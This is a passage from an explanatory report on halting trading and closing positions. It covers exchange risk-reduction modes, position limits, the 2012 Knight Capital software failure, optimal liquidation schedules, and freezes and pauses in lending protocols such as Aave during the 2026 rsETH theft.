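3. If a new order increases an open position, NSE checks whether the broker has enough margin for it and rejects the order if not.
4. NSE takes only immediate-or-cancel orders, so any part of an order that does not trade at once disappears.
5. When margins take up less than 85 percent of the capital, the broker returns to normal trading.

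Cancelling old orders and refusing to let new ones wait solves the problem of the two exit orders. No orders are ever waiting, so W is zero and NSE only has to compare each sale with the current position. But a broker in this mode cannot leave a stop order in the market, or offer to sell at a slightly better price and wait for a buyer. It has to take current prices, and if nobody is buying, it has to keep trying.

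Risk reduction mode is looser than a strict entry halt. A broker with 100 million rupees of capital, 90 million of it in use, can still open positions that need up to 10 million. NSE Clearing's *Introduction of Risk Reduction Mode* (2018), issued when the mode was brought to the debt market, presents it as a way to avoid "disablements", in which a broker loses the ability to trade. A broker that starts closing positions when 90 percent of its capital is in use may never reach the point where the exchange has to disable it.

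If NSE counts open positions contract by contract, a broker can close one side of a hedge without a margin check, and its margin requirement may then exceed the margin it has available. SEBI's minimum standard for brokers prevents this by requiring exchanges to check every new order for sufficient margin, including orders that reduce a position. Most genuine exits would pass this check because they free up margin. But if the exchange calculates the requirement for each order separately, as though the order were opening a position, the check could stop a broker with no margin left from closing its positions.

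The gap between 90 and 85 percent keeps a broker from repeatedly entering and leaving restrictions. With a single threshold at 90, a broker at 90.1 percent would lose all its waiting orders, close a small position, drop to 89.9 and return to normal. A minor price move could then push it back over the threshold, and NSE would cancel all its orders again. With the gap, the broker in the example has to free more than 5 million rupees of margin before it can trade normally, and it then has some room before the next cancellation. The drawback is that a broker that has come down to 86 percent is still restricted, although one that reached 86 percent from below is not.

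A broker can also enter the mode without placing an order. In the share market, SEBI requires exchanges to update an important part of the margin at least five times a day. If a broker is using 88 percent of its capital and its margins rise by 5 percent, it will be using 92.4 percent.

NSE has changed its thresholds for risk reduction mode. For currency derivatives, Business Standard reported in 2014 that brokers would enter the mode at 95 percent and leave it below 90. NSCCL's *Risk Reduction Mode at 90%* (2017), a circular from NSE's clearing company under its earlier name, lowered these thresholds to 90 and 85. The debt market has used the same thresholds since December 2018, and NSE's commodity rules also use them. SEBI's minimum standard has no gap between the entry and exit thresholds, so a broker enters at 90 percent and leaves as soon as it drops below that level. Exchanges may set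 stricter rules, so NSE is free to add a gap.

In November 2018 SEBI lowered the entry point from 90 to 85 percent to allow for delays in passing information, as part of a plan to let clearing companies work together. SEBI's *Interoperability among Clearing Corporations* (2020) restored 90 percent after consultation. TaxGuru's *SEBI Proposes Settlement and Risk Management Changes to Ease Compliance for MIIs* (2026) reported that SEBI asked for comments in August 2026 on revising the chapter that contains these figures, so they may change again.

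### Counting only today's trades

CFE does not let a firm trade a futures product until its clearing firm has set limits on how far the firm can go long or short. Cboe compares those limits with two figures:

net long = buys waiting + buys executed − sells executed

net short = sells waiting + sells executed − buys executed

Each figure includes the waiting orders that could raise it and excludes those that could lower it. For example, if a trader leaves two orders to sell 100 contracts each, the net short figure includes all 200. The formula for two exit orders is cautious in the same way.

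But both figures cover only the current trading day. Suppose a trader bought 100 contracts yesterday and wants to sell them this morning, and her clearing firm has set a short limit of 60. Cboe's calculation starts from zero, so her sales count as a growing short position even though she is closing a long one. If she sells in small orders, Cboe begins rejecting them at around 60, leaving her with about 40 contracts she cannot sell. She could still buy, however, and with a long limit of 100, she could have doubled her position to 200 before Cboe stopped her.

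A clearing firm that knows about the overnight position can prevent this by setting a higher short limit. It can also raise the limit during the day. The increase takes effect immediately unless the clearing firm is also changing how it groups its firms' accounts, in which case the new file takes effect the next trading day. Clearing firms and traders can ask for emails when a firm approaches a limit and when it reaches it. If the limit is reached and not raised, the trader can wait until 4 p.m. Chicago time, when CFE changes the trading date and the count starts again.

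Cboe does combine some closely related products. Its volatility futures come in a standard size and a mini size worth a tenth as much, and the calculation counts ten minis as one standard contract. Buying 10 standard contracts and selling 100 minis therefore cancel out once both have traded. Cboe rounds fractions up, so a single mini can count as a whole contract against the limit.

### A limit of zero

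A position limit can serve as an entry halt if the venue knows the trader's full position. Bitnomial lets risk managers set limits for each account and contract, and rejects any order that would exceed a limit if filled. When the limits are zero, the exchange accepts only orders that close positions.

This is equivalent to the earlier formula. If a trader is long q and has W contracts waiting to be sold, a new sale of s could at worst leave her short by s + W − q. With a short limit of zero, this figure cannot exceed zero, so s + W cannot exceed q. The exchange rejects any purchase because it would add to a long position that is already over its limit. A risk manager can therefore restrict an account to exits by changing two numbers, and the change takes effect immediately.

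The zero limit works only if q includes contracts carried over from the previous day, so Bitnomial lets clearing firms send it a file of positions at the start of each day. If a clearing firm sends the wrong file, the limit will permit and refuse the wrong orders, as an entry halt does when it relies on a faulty record.

Setting the same limits to zero at CFE would not have this effect. Cboe's calculation ignores the overnight position, so it would treat the trader's first sale as a new short position. A firm whose settings are all zero cannot send any orders there, and a clearing firm can cause this by accident. Under Cboe's default arrangement, a clearing firm that changes one setting has to upload a file with the settings for all its firms. If it leaves one out, Cboe shows a warning naming the missing firm. If the person uploading the file continues anyway, Cboe sets that firm's limits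 to zero, and the firm cannot sell what it holds until somebody uploads a new file.

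## Closing positions after the stop: by whom, how fast and at what cost

An entry halt allows a firm to sell what it holds, but someone still has to decide how quickly to sell and carry out the sales. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had to make that decision about billions of dollars of shares it had not meant to trade.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated what went wrong, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to a piece of software that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

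Knight's order router, SMARS, took in customers' orders and split them into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. It contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg had a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

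In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag started Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders for customer orders that had already been filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that these orders were filled but did not pass this on to SMARS.

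Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. When it stopped after about 45 minutes, Knight was long roughly $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short roughly $3.15 billion in 74 others.

The account that collected these trades had a $2 million position limit, but nothing connected the limit to the router. At the open, senior staff saw the position growing on a monitor that lagged in heavy trading and showed inaccurate figures. The account also held trades from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Technicians searched for the fault while the router kept running. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those too.

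Knight had an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies, triggered if they lost too much money. It had none for SMARS and no procedure for this kind of emergency. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

### Getting rid of the shares

The cheapest way out of a mistaken trade is to have the exchange cancel it. On 1 August, Knight's trades were cancelled in only six stocks, whose prices had swung by at least 30 percent, according to InvestmentNews' *On the ropes, Knight Capital seeks buyers* (2012). Knight asked the SEC for more relief, but the SEC refused. Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, said he "would have liked to see more flexibility", Lincoln Daily News (2012) reported. Goldman Sachs did better a year later, after a faulty upgrade sent out many mispriced options orders. Two of the exchanges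 involved cancelled about 80 percent of the erroneous contracts traded there, according to a Reuters report excerpted by Better Markets, a campaign group.

Until the exchange decides whether to cancel a firm's purchases, the firm does not know what it owns. If it sells the shares immediately and the exchange then cancels the original purchase, the sale leaves the firm short.

Knight had to close nearly all of the positions by trading. Its traders cut the total from about $7 billion to about $4.6 billion by the end of the day, according to Business Standard's *Knight Capital held $7 bn of stocks due to glitch* (2012), which cited the Wall Street Journal. Brokers must keep capital against the shares they hold, and Knight did not have enough to open the next morning still holding $4.6 billion in shares. It had also sold many shares short without arranging to borrow any, so it needed shares to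 deliver to the buyers.

Goldman Sachs bought shares from Knight at a large discount, according to *Getco Wins Knight With $2 Billion Sweetened Offer* (2012). The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012) quotes Knight's 2 August statement that it had traded out of the entire position.

Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2012, reports a trading loss of $457.6 million, or $468.1 million with legal and professional costs. The firm had $365 million in cash. On 6 August, investors put in $400 million in return for most of the company. In July 2013 Knight merged with another trading firm, GETCO, to form KCG, which urged the CFTC to let firms reduce their risk manually after a kill switch is triggered.

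### What the stop could have saved

The SEC gave a single figure, more than $460 million, for two kinds of loss. Knight's own orders moved prices against it while its system was sending them, and closing the resulting positions then cost it more money.

In an invented example, a stock stands at $10 before the open. Power Peg's buying drives it up to $11, and Knight pays $10.60 on average. When the buying stops, the price falls back to $10, so Knight has lost 60 cents a share before it tries to sell. If it then sells to a bank at $9.80, it loses another 20 cents. Only that 20 cents depends on how Knight closes the position, although its accounts will show the full 80 cents as a loss on the sale. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) reported that Knight's actual losses seemed to come from selling overvalued shares back into the market.

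The first kind of loss must have been large. In 37 of the stocks, the SEC found, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Each percentage point on $6.65 billion of positions is worth about $66 million. If Knight's prices were on average 5 percent worse than those the stocks returned to, that accounts for some $330 million, and about $125 million is left for closing out. At 3 percent, closing out becomes the larger part, at about $258 million. (Both estimates ignore shares that Knight bought and resold within the 45 minutes.)

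Knight's unwanted positions grew by nearly $150 million a minute. At that rate, disconnecting the router 40 minutes earlier, at 9:35, would have left the firm with about $740 million of them and saved more money than any method of selling could have.

Knight may also have paid more than it needed to for speed. An article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes its rush to cut the position as a fire sale. The long and short sides nearly balanced, so a general rise or fall in the market would have done little harm. If the remaining $4.6 billion was spread evenly over the 154 stocks, and each stock's own price moved independently by a typical 2 percent a day, the position would have gained or lost only about $7 million on a typical day. A 1 percent discount on $4.6 billion is $46 million. The risk was higher if a few stocks made up most of the position, but price risk alone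 hardly justified selling everything overnight. Knight was in a hurry because of the capital rules and because customers had already begun sending their orders elsewhere.

### Holding risk and selling cost

A firm without such a deadline can weigh the risk of holding a position against the cost of selling it. If it holds a position worth X for a time t, the standard deviation of its gain or loss is

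X × σ × √t

where σ is the daily volatility and t is measured in trading days. The square root is there because price moves partly cancel out, so holding for four times as long only doubles the risk.

For a $10 million position with a daily volatility of 2 percent, one hour of a 6.5-hour trading day gives

$10,000,000 × 0.02 × √(1/6.5) ≈ $78,000

Ten minutes gives about $32,000.

Selling has two main costs. Buyers bid slightly below the middle price, and a large sale pushes the price down as it proceeds, an effect called *price impact*. The square-root model, one of several in Gatheral (2011), *Optimal order execution*, is a common way to estimate price impact. In its simplest form, the impact as a fraction of the price is about σ × √(Q/V), where σ is the daily volatility (here 2 percent), Q is the size of the order and V is the volume that normally trades in a day. If the $10 million is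 1 percent of daily volume, the impact is 0.02 × √0.01, or 0.2 percent, which is $20,000. If it is 10 percent of daily volume, the impact is about $63,000.

So the firm can pay $20,000, plus perhaps $2,000 for the gap between buying and selling prices, to avoid an hour of risk with a standard deviation of $78,000. The $22,000 is a certain cost, while the price is about as likely to rise during the hour as to fall. Paying to close quickly therefore lowers the firm's average result, but a firm that could not survive a large loss in that hour would still do it.

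A firm that waits an hour and then sells everything bears the full hour's risk and has the same market impact as if it had sold everything immediately. Selling evenly through the hour is less risky because the position shrinks as the firm sells, and the standard deviation of the outcome is about $45,000. Waiting is worthwhile only if the firm learns something or more buyers turn up while it waits.

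### The Almgren–Chriss schedule

The standard method for deciding how fast to sell comes from Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*. They assumed that the price gets worse in proportion to the speed of selling, and looked for the schedule that minimises

expected cost + λ × variance

The number λ (lambda) is the trader's *risk aversion*, the amount of extra expected cost she will accept to remove one unit of variance. When trading is continuous, the best schedule is

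x(t) = X × sinh(κ(T − t)) / sinh(κT), with κ = √(λσ²/η)

Here x(t) is the amount she still holds at time t, T is her deadline, and η (eta) measures how much the price worsens when she sells faster. The function sinh is nearly a straight line for small numbers and grows exponentially for large ones. So when λ is close to zero, she sells at a steady rate. As λ rises, κ rises too, and she sells more of the position at the start.

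Suppose she has one hour to sell the $10 million, and selling at a steady rate would cost $20,000 in impact.

| Risk aversion | κT | Still held after 30 minutes | Expected impact cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0 | $5.0 million | $20,000 | $45,000 |
| Moderate | 2 | $3.2 million | $24,000 | $37,000 |
| High (nine times moderate) | 6 | $0.5 million | $60,000 | $23,000 |

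The first reduction in risk is cheaper than the next. Going from almost no risk aversion to a moderate level adds $4,000 to the expected cost and removes $8,000 of standard deviation, but removing the next $14,000 of standard deviation adds $36,000. Almgren and Chriss use the term *efficient frontier* for the combinations of risk and expected cost at which no schedule can lower the risk without raising the expected cost.

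According to *Optimal basket liquidation with finite time horizon for CARA investors*, many execution programs that traders use are based on models of this family. The models are less reliable in an emergency, when volatility and impact can both jump. The trader then has reason to sell faster because of the volatility and more slowly because of the impact. If volatility σ triples while impact η rises ninefold, κ does not change, so the optimal schedule is the same as on a quiet day but the expected cost is nine times as high.

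The right λ also depends on who is selling. A trading firm pays the whole selling cost and keeps any gain if the price recovers. Its clearing firm gets none of the gain and loses money only if the losses exceed the trader's deposit and the trader cannot pay the rest. A clearing firm that takes over the position will therefore tend to sell faster than the owner would, which is a good reason for the owner to keep a way to sell before that happens.

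### How automatic close-outs fail

A forced close-out usually follows a cruder schedule than this, often a single order to sell everything, and the exchange may reject that order. In December 2018, CME paused trading in share-index futures several times, for ten seconds each, as prices fell at the overnight open. During the pauses it rejected market orders, which execute at any price, and immediate-or-cancel orders, but it accepted limit orders, which set the worst price the trader will take. investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures* reported that programs selling large orders in slices had many of the slices rejected. A close-out routine that sends one market order and treats the rejection as final would leave the position open, while one that retries every millisecond may exceed the exchange's message limit.

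CME would have accepted limit orders, but NSE's risk reduction mode accepts only immediate-or-cancel orders, so a routine has to follow each venue's rules. It also has to distinguish between kinds of pause. FIA lists some in which an exchange takes no orders and others in which it collects orders without matching them.

When trading is open, there may be too few buyers. Suppose the routine sends a market order to sell the 100 index futures when buyers want 20 contracts at each of 4,980, 4,979, 4,975, 4,960 and 4,930. The average price is 4,964.8, and the firm receives $76,000 less than if it had sold every contract at the best bid. With a limit of 4,975, it would sell 60 contracts at an average of 4,978 and keep 40. A very low limit, set to make sure of a sale, can also fail because many exchanges hold or reject orders priced too far from the market. FIA warns that these price bands can become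 too narrow in stressed conditions, when a forced close-out is most likely to run.

Lost confirmations are more dangerous, because they can turn a close-out into a new position. Suppose a firm holds 100 contracts, and its routine sends an order to sell them, receives no confirmation, and sends the order again. If both orders trade, the firm is short 100 contracts. Confirmations can go missing for a long time. When Facebook's shares began trading in May 2012, Popper reported, Nasdaq did not register Knight's trades for hours, and Knight lost $35.4 million.

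A routine programmed to "sell until the position is zero" will keep selling past zero if its position record stops updating. Power Peg failed in much the same way, because it had no count of what it had already traded and kept buying and selling. Reduce-only orders prevent this where the venue offers them and has the correct position on record. Elsewhere, the routine can fix the total at the start and never send more than that, counting unconfirmed orders as filled. This may leave part of the position unsold, but it cannot create a new one.

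FIA also recommends disabling a strategy after a set number of repeated trades until an authorised person turns it back on. A close-out that sells in 50 slices could trip such a limit halfway through. A firm that uses both should therefore give the close-out its own limit, based on the total quantity.

Even a faultless close-out routine can do damage when other firms run similar ones. The investment research firm CXO Advisory, summarising a paper by the economist Andrew Lo, gives the example of August 2007, when hedge funds with similar portfolios suddenly unwound them. Under the square-root model, one firm that sells 1 percent of a day's volume loses 0.2 percent of the price. If ten firms each sell that much together, each loses more than 0.6 percent. The lower price may then trigger an eleventh firm's close-out. A firm can reduce this danger by closing out in stages, but it cannot know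 how many others have set the same trigger.

### Which fault, and who sells

Whether the exits should run, and who should run them, depends on what has broken.

| Fault | Should exits run? | Who should run them? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad strategy: the program works but makes poor decisions | Yes, immediately | The same program's exit routine, or an independent one |
| Wrong position record | Only after a check against the exchange's or clearing firm's record | A person, or an independent routine using the corrected record |
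| Faulty order sender | Yes, once somebody has disconnected the sender and counted its last trades | An independent routine or a person, through another connection |
| Stolen credentials | Not under those credentials | A person, with new credentials or through the clearing firm |
| Venue failure | Not on that venue until it confirms which trades took place | A person, who may be able to hedge elsewhere |

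A bad strategy is the only fault for which the same program is a reasonable choice. Its records and connection still work, and it can start selling within milliseconds. But the firm has to be sure of the diagnosis, since a program that has lost track of its position can also look like one that is making poor decisions. (An AI agent asked to clean up after its own mistake raises the same doubt.)

If an independent exit routine reads the same position record as the faulty program, it will make the same wrong trade, and if it uses the same router, it will fail when the router does. Knight's traders could not safely have closed the position through SMARS while Power Peg was running there, because any order carrying the flag might have set off thousands more. FIA suggests that a firm's own kill switch may be separate from the trading application, with both the trader and the person responsible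 for risk able to use it. The exit routine needs the same separation and its own source for the position, such as the clearing firm.

Stolen credentials are the clearest case against allowing positions to be closed during a halt. A thief can profit without opening a new position by selling the firm's holding in a thinly traded share to himself at half its value. Because the sale reduces the firm's position, a halt that blocks only new entries would let it through. A price limit would help, but a thief with enough access may be able to change it.

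When a venue fails, orders sent to close a position may have traded, may still be waiting, or may have been lost. Sending them again risks doubling them, and using another exchange risks hedging a position that no longer exists. A person can phone the venue and ask. If she cannot get an answer, she can hedge half the position, which is crude but limits the worst case. She is then left with half the original exposure if the orders did not trade, or an opposite position of that size if they did.

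### Ten minutes with everything stopped

The strongest case for a brief full halt is that nobody may know which of the five faults has occurred when the switch is pulled, and four of them require somebody to check something or change connections before the exits can safely run.

Waiting ten minutes before selling adds modest risk. Over that time, the change in the value of the $10 million position has a standard deviation of $32,000, but the wait does not increase the average loss if the price is as likely to rise as to fall. If the firm then sells evenly over an hour, the standard deviation of its total loss is about $55,000, compared with $45,000 if it had started immediately.

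Acting on a wrong record costs more. If a faulty record leads a firm that is $10 million short to sell another $10 million, the sale costs $20,000 and buying back the resulting $20 million costs about $57,000. Closing the real position correctly would have cost $20,000, so the mistake adds about $57,000, and the firm carries twice the risk until it corrects the error. If the chance of such an error is one in five, acting immediately adds about $11,000 to the cost on average. A firm could reasonably pay that to avoid the extra risk of waiting, but it could also reasonably wait. Knight's technicians made things worse by acting on a wrong diagnosis, which is another reason to stop first.

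A firm need not stay stopped until it has found the cause of the fault. Knight's staff spent 45 minutes looking for theirs. To start selling safely, a firm needs only a position figure it can trust and a working connection. It can often establish both within minutes by comparing its own record with the exchange's drop copy and the clearing firm's figures. A trader can then sell by hand while the search for the bug continues.

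The case for waiting also weakens quickly when the market is moving fast or the firm has borrowed heavily. The firm with 100 index futures holds exposure to $25 million of shares on a deposit of $1.25 million. If volatility jumps to 5 percent a day, a full halt of ten minutes puts about $200,000 at risk, or 16 percent of the deposit, and an hour puts about $490,000 at risk, or 39 percent. The firm can probably absorb a ten-minute loss, but it may not survive if nobody remembers to end a halt that was meant to be brief.

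A full halt of this kind therefore needs a time limit and a named person who can sell when that limit is reached. After the ten minutes are up, the program should stay blocked, unlike with CFE's block, which simply expires. The trader should then be able to close the position through a connection that the program cannot use.

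## Freezing and pausing in automated lending protocols

A lending protocol is a set of programs, called smart contracts, that make loans on a blockchain without a bank. These programs are usually the only way to repay a loan or withdraw a deposit, so users have fewer ways around a halt than traders on an exchange do. A trader whom an exchange has blocked can phone her clearing firm or sell through another connection.

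Suppliers deposit a token in a shared pool, called a reserve, to earn interest. Borrowers take tokens out of the pool after depositing other tokens as collateral, which must be worth more than the loan. The protocol cannot pursue a borrower who doesn't pay, so it relies on liquidation, the forced sale of the collateral to repay the loan. Once the collateral is worth too little, anyone may repay some of the debt and take collateral of the same value plus a bonus. Aave, the largest lending protocol, decides when this can happen by calculating a *health factor*:

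health factor = collateral value × liquidation threshold / debt

Suppose a borrower deposits $100,000 of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and borrows $80,000. With a liquidation threshold of 83 percent, her health factor is 1.04. If the price of ether falls by 4 percent, her health factor drops below 1 and her collateral can be liquidated.

### Two ways to halt a reserve

Aave's administrators can either freeze a reserve or pause it. Aave's *Frozen Markets and Reserves* lists what users can still do in each case:

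| Action | Frozen reserve | Paused reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Blocked | Blocked |
| Borrow | Blocked | Blocked |
| Repay | Allowed | Blocked |
| Withdraw | Allowed | Blocked |
| Liquidate | Allowed | Blocked |
| Transfer a supplier's claim to someone else | Allowed | Blocked |

A freeze is an entry halt, and a pause is a full halt. A freeze is simpler than an entry halt at a trading venue because the protocol doesn't have to check what the user already holds. A repayment can only reduce a debt, whereas a sell order may open or close a position.

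The freeze still wrongly treats every deposit as new exposure, even when a borrower close to liquidation wants to add collateral to make her loan safer. If she borrowed against ether and Aave has frozen the ether reserve, she has to repay part of the loan or deposit a different token.

In Aave's version 2, administrators could pause only the whole pool. In version 3 they can pause a single reserve, so a problem with one token doesn't have to trap users of the others.

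Compound, another lending protocol, gives its emergency administrator less power. According to Gauntlet (2023), a risk-management firm, Compound's "pause guardian" can block new deposits, loans, transfers and liquidations but cannot block repayments or withdrawals. The guardian also cannot lift a block, which takes a governance vote. A guardian who panics, or a thief who steals the guardian's keys, therefore cannot trap users in their positions. But the guardian also cannot stop someone from using a fault in the withdrawal code to empty the pool.

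### When the deadline keeps running

A pause can be worse than no halt at all if it stops the borrower from repaying but does not stop the process that takes her collateral. In February 2025, reviewers on CodeHawks, a site for public code audits, found this fault in a protocol from Regnum Aurum Acquisition Corp (RAAC). RAAC gives a borrower a few days of grace to repay after a liquidation starts. CodeHawks' *Forced Liquidation Due to whenNotPaused Modifier on repay Function* gives an example with seven days:

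1. A liquidation starts, and the borrower's seven days begin.
2. On day 5, an administrator pauses the protocol, which blocks repayments.
3. On day 6, she tries to repay, and the contract rejects the payment.
4. On day 7, her time runs out. The function that completes a liquidation ignores the pause, so she loses her collateral even though she had the money to repay.

CodeHawks' *Pausing Contract Prevents Users from Avoiding Liquidation* proposes three remedies. The most direct is to leave two functions open during a pause: the one for repaying a loan and the one for closing a liquidation after repayment. A borrower needs both to stop a liquidation, and RAAC's pause blocks both.

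Another remedy is to pause liquidations along with repayments, but this may only postpone the loss. If the pause lasts from day 5 to day 10 and the borrower's deadline remains day 7, she can no longer save her collateral when the protocol restarts.

The reviewer's remaining proposal was to extend the deadline by the length of the pause, so that the borrower would still have two days after the restart. The sample code has its own bug, because it adds the time only when somebody tries to complete the liquidation during the pause, and adds more with every further attempt.

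Extending deadlines does not help a borrower whose loan was healthy when the pause began, because she had no deadline to extend. If the price of her collateral falls while she cannot repay, her loan may be open to liquidation as soon as the protocol restarts. RAAC would then give her its usual multi-day grace period, but Aave's ordinary liquidations have no waiting period, so she could lose collateral there within seconds. CodeHawks' *user doesn't have option to repay when protocol is paused* recommends either allowing repayment during the pause or giving borrowers extra time after it.

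Interest also adds slowly to a debt that the borrower cannot repay. At 10 percent a year, it would take about four and a half months to make the $80,000 loan in the earlier example eligible for liquidation, while a 4 percent fall in the price of ether, which can happen in an hour, would have the same effect.

A grace period after a restart can cost suppliers money. If the collateral's price keeps falling during that time, the collateral may end up worth less than the loan, and suppliers bear the difference. Leaving repayment open costs them nothing as long as the repayment code works, so a protocol needs the grace period mainly when it has to block repayment too.

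Aave's version 3 has a grace period for some accidental halts. Gauntlet explains that Aave's Price Oracle Sentinel blocks borrowing and delays liquidations when a price feed malfunctions or a layer-2 network goes down. (Layer-2 networks are cheaper blockchains built on top of Ethereum, and several have their own Aave markets.) During a network outage, borrowers cannot send a repayment even though Aave's code would accept it.

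### What version 4 changed

Aave's version 4 keeps the distinction between freezing and pausing. According to ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Aave V4 Smart Contracts* (2026), pausing a reserve blocks both repayments and liquidations, so liquidators cannot take a borrower's collateral while the borrower is unable to repay. Version 4 keeps its tokens in central contracts called hubs, where administrators freeze a token by setting the limits on supplying and borrowing it to zero, much as Bitnomial's risk managers do with position limits.

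ChainSecurity found a fault in an early version that was nearly the opposite of RAAC's. Each liquidation updated the interest terms on all the borrower's loans, and the update failed if Aave had paused any of the borrowed tokens. A dishonest borrower could take out a large loan along with a tiny loan in every other available token. If Aave later paused any one of those tokens, nobody could liquidate that borrower. Aave fixed this by allowing the update for paused tokens.

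Version 4 also protects existing borrowers when Aave tightens its lending terms. They keep the old terms when they repay or add collateral, but move to the new ones when they borrow more or withdraw collateral. Borrowers can therefore make their loans safer without the stricter terms exposing them to liquidation.

### The rsETH theft

In April 2026, a theft from another project severely strained Aave's freeze. Kelp DAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether deposited to earn rewards. A bridge makes rsETH usable on other networks by locking tokens on Ethereum and issuing copies elsewhere. At 17:35 UTC on 18 April, an attacker sent the bridge a forged message that needed only one verifier's approval. The bridge released 116,500 locked tokens, worth about $292 million, leaving most of the copies unbacked.

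According to Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026), the attacker deposited 89,567 rsETH on Aave as collateral and borrowed about $193 million, nearly all of it in WETH, a token version of ether. Aave's price feed kept valuing rsETH at its normal rate, so the attacker's health factors stayed just above 1, too high for anyone to liquidate the loans.

According to Aave's *rsETH incident* (2026), Aave's Guardian, an elected group with emergency powers, started freezing rsETH at 18:52. The freeze blocked new loans against rsETH, but the attacker already had the WETH.

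Suppliers were already withdrawing their funds. Glassnode's *Anatomy of a Liquidity Freeze* (2026) shows that the WETH available on Aave's main Ethereum market fell from $689 million at 17:00 to $1.5 million at 19:00. The attacker's loans there account for about $122 million of the fall, and suppliers' withdrawals probably account for most of the rest. Aave still allowed withdrawals, but it had lent out all the WETH that remained, so a supplier could get hers back only if a borrower repaid or somebody else made a deposit.

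Some suppliers who could not withdraw their WETH used it as collateral to borrow stablecoins, which are tokens meant to be worth a dollar each, and took those out instead. They borrowed about $300 million, and by 05:00 the next morning the pools of the two main stablecoins had also run out.

The Guardian then froze WETH on six markets and stopped people from borrowing against it. Aave's report dates the freeze to about 02:00 on 20 April, but Glassnode puts it at 02:28 on 19 April. The earlier date is probably right, because the notice of the freeze on Aave's forum appears before a reply that Pablo (2026) posted in *rsETH incident* at 11:35 on 19 April.

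On four layer-2 networks, Aave also cut the top interest rate on WETH loans to 3 percent, down from between 8.5 and 10.5 percent. It wanted to protect people who had borrowed almost as much as their collateral allowed. A user on Aave's forum objected that this would make WETH even harder to withdraw. Low rates give borrowers little reason to repay and new suppliers little reason to deposit.

The size of the loss depended on a decision by Kelp. About 112,000 rsETH had nothing behind them, and Kelp could either spread the loss over every holder or leave it with holders of the copies on other networks:

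| | Loss spread over all holders | Loss only on the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the value of rsETH | 15% everywhere | 74% on other networks, none on Ethereum |
| Aave's estimated bad debt | $123.7 million | $230.1 million |
| Share of WETH deposits lost on Ethereum | 1.5% | None |
| Share of WETH deposits lost on Mantle, a layer-2 network | 9.5% | 71% |

Bad debt is the part of a loan that remains unpaid after the lender has taken all the collateral. Suppose somebody borrowed $93 against $100 of rsETH. If rsETH fell by 15 percent, the collateral would be worth $85 and the lenders would lose $8. If it fell by 74 percent, they would lose $67. Spreading the loss across many more loans produces less bad debt because the spare collateral in each loan absorbs part of it.

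### Exits that pass on a loss

An entry halt normally allows both repayments and withdrawals, because both end a commitment. In April 2026, however, the two affected the users who remained differently.

Suppose suppliers have put 1,000 ether into a pool, and borrowers will never repay 50 of it. If the suppliers share the loss in proportion to their deposits, each loses 5 percent. The table shows what happens when someone exits a 100-ether commitment.

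| Way out | Effect on the remaining suppliers |
|---|---|
| A borrower repays a good loan | They still lose 5%, and that loan can no longer go bad |
| A supplier withdraws | They lose 50 out of 900, or 5.6% |
| A supplier cancels her claim against a borrower's debt | They lose 5.6% |
| A supplier sells her claim to somebody else | They still lose 5%, and the buyer takes over her share |
| A supplier borrows stablecoins against her claim and leaves | They still lose 5%, but the suppliers of stablecoins may now lose money too |

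Repayment removes risk from the system, but when a protocol has taken a loss, suppliers who withdraw at full value leave the others to share all of it. If the loss is 5 percent of deposits and suppliers holding half the deposits withdraw, the rest lose 10 percent. This gives every supplier a reason to leave first, as in a bank run.

Cancelling a claim against a debt takes no ether out of the pool. Fluid, another lending protocol, owed Aave about $1.5 billion in ether. A user on Aave's forum described how Fluid accepted suppliers' claims, used them to repay its own debt, and gave the suppliers other ether-based tokens in return. It handled $136 million in 48 hours. The exchange helped people who were stuck and reduced borrowing, but the suppliers who used it still escaped any share of the loss.

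Selling a claim is fairer to those who stay because the buyer knows about the risk and pays less as a result. One user reported that he could sell his claims on two layer-2 networks only at a loss of more than 50 percent. A freeze allows such sales, but a pause blocks them.

When WETH suppliers borrow stablecoins against their deposits, their losses can spread to people who never lent any ether. On Mantle, a supplier could normally borrow $80.50 against $100 of WETH. If she had borrowed the full amount and WETH suppliers there had then lost 71 percent, her claim would have been worth about $29, leaving stablecoin suppliers short by about $52. On Ethereum, the worst estimate was a loss of 1.5 percent, so her claim would still have covered the loan unless the price of ether also fell sharply.

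A pool can make withdrawals fair by deducting each supplier's share of the loss when she withdraws. In the example, it would pay 95 ether for a claim of 100, and the remaining suppliers would also lose 5 percent. But Aave could not set a fair deduction in April because it did not know how Kelp would allocate the loss. On Mantle, the right deduction might have been anywhere from nothing to 71 percent.

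### Whether to lift the WETH freeze

Aave reopened WETH on its main Ethereum market on 21 April but did not let people borrow against it, according to The Defiant's *Aave Partially Unfreezes WETH After Kelp Bridge Exploit*. WETH stayed frozen on the layer-2 networks.

The best argument for reopening was that the pool needed new deposits. Glassnode concluded that the freeze had closed the main way the pool could have refilled. Liquidators also needed WETH in the pool. When they seize WETH collateral from an empty pool, they receive only a claim on the pool, which ties up their money until somebody repays. Fewer liquidators will then take part, and bad loans will stay open longer. Aave estimated that a 20 percent fall in the price of ether would expose about $53 million of other debt on Ethereum to liquidation.

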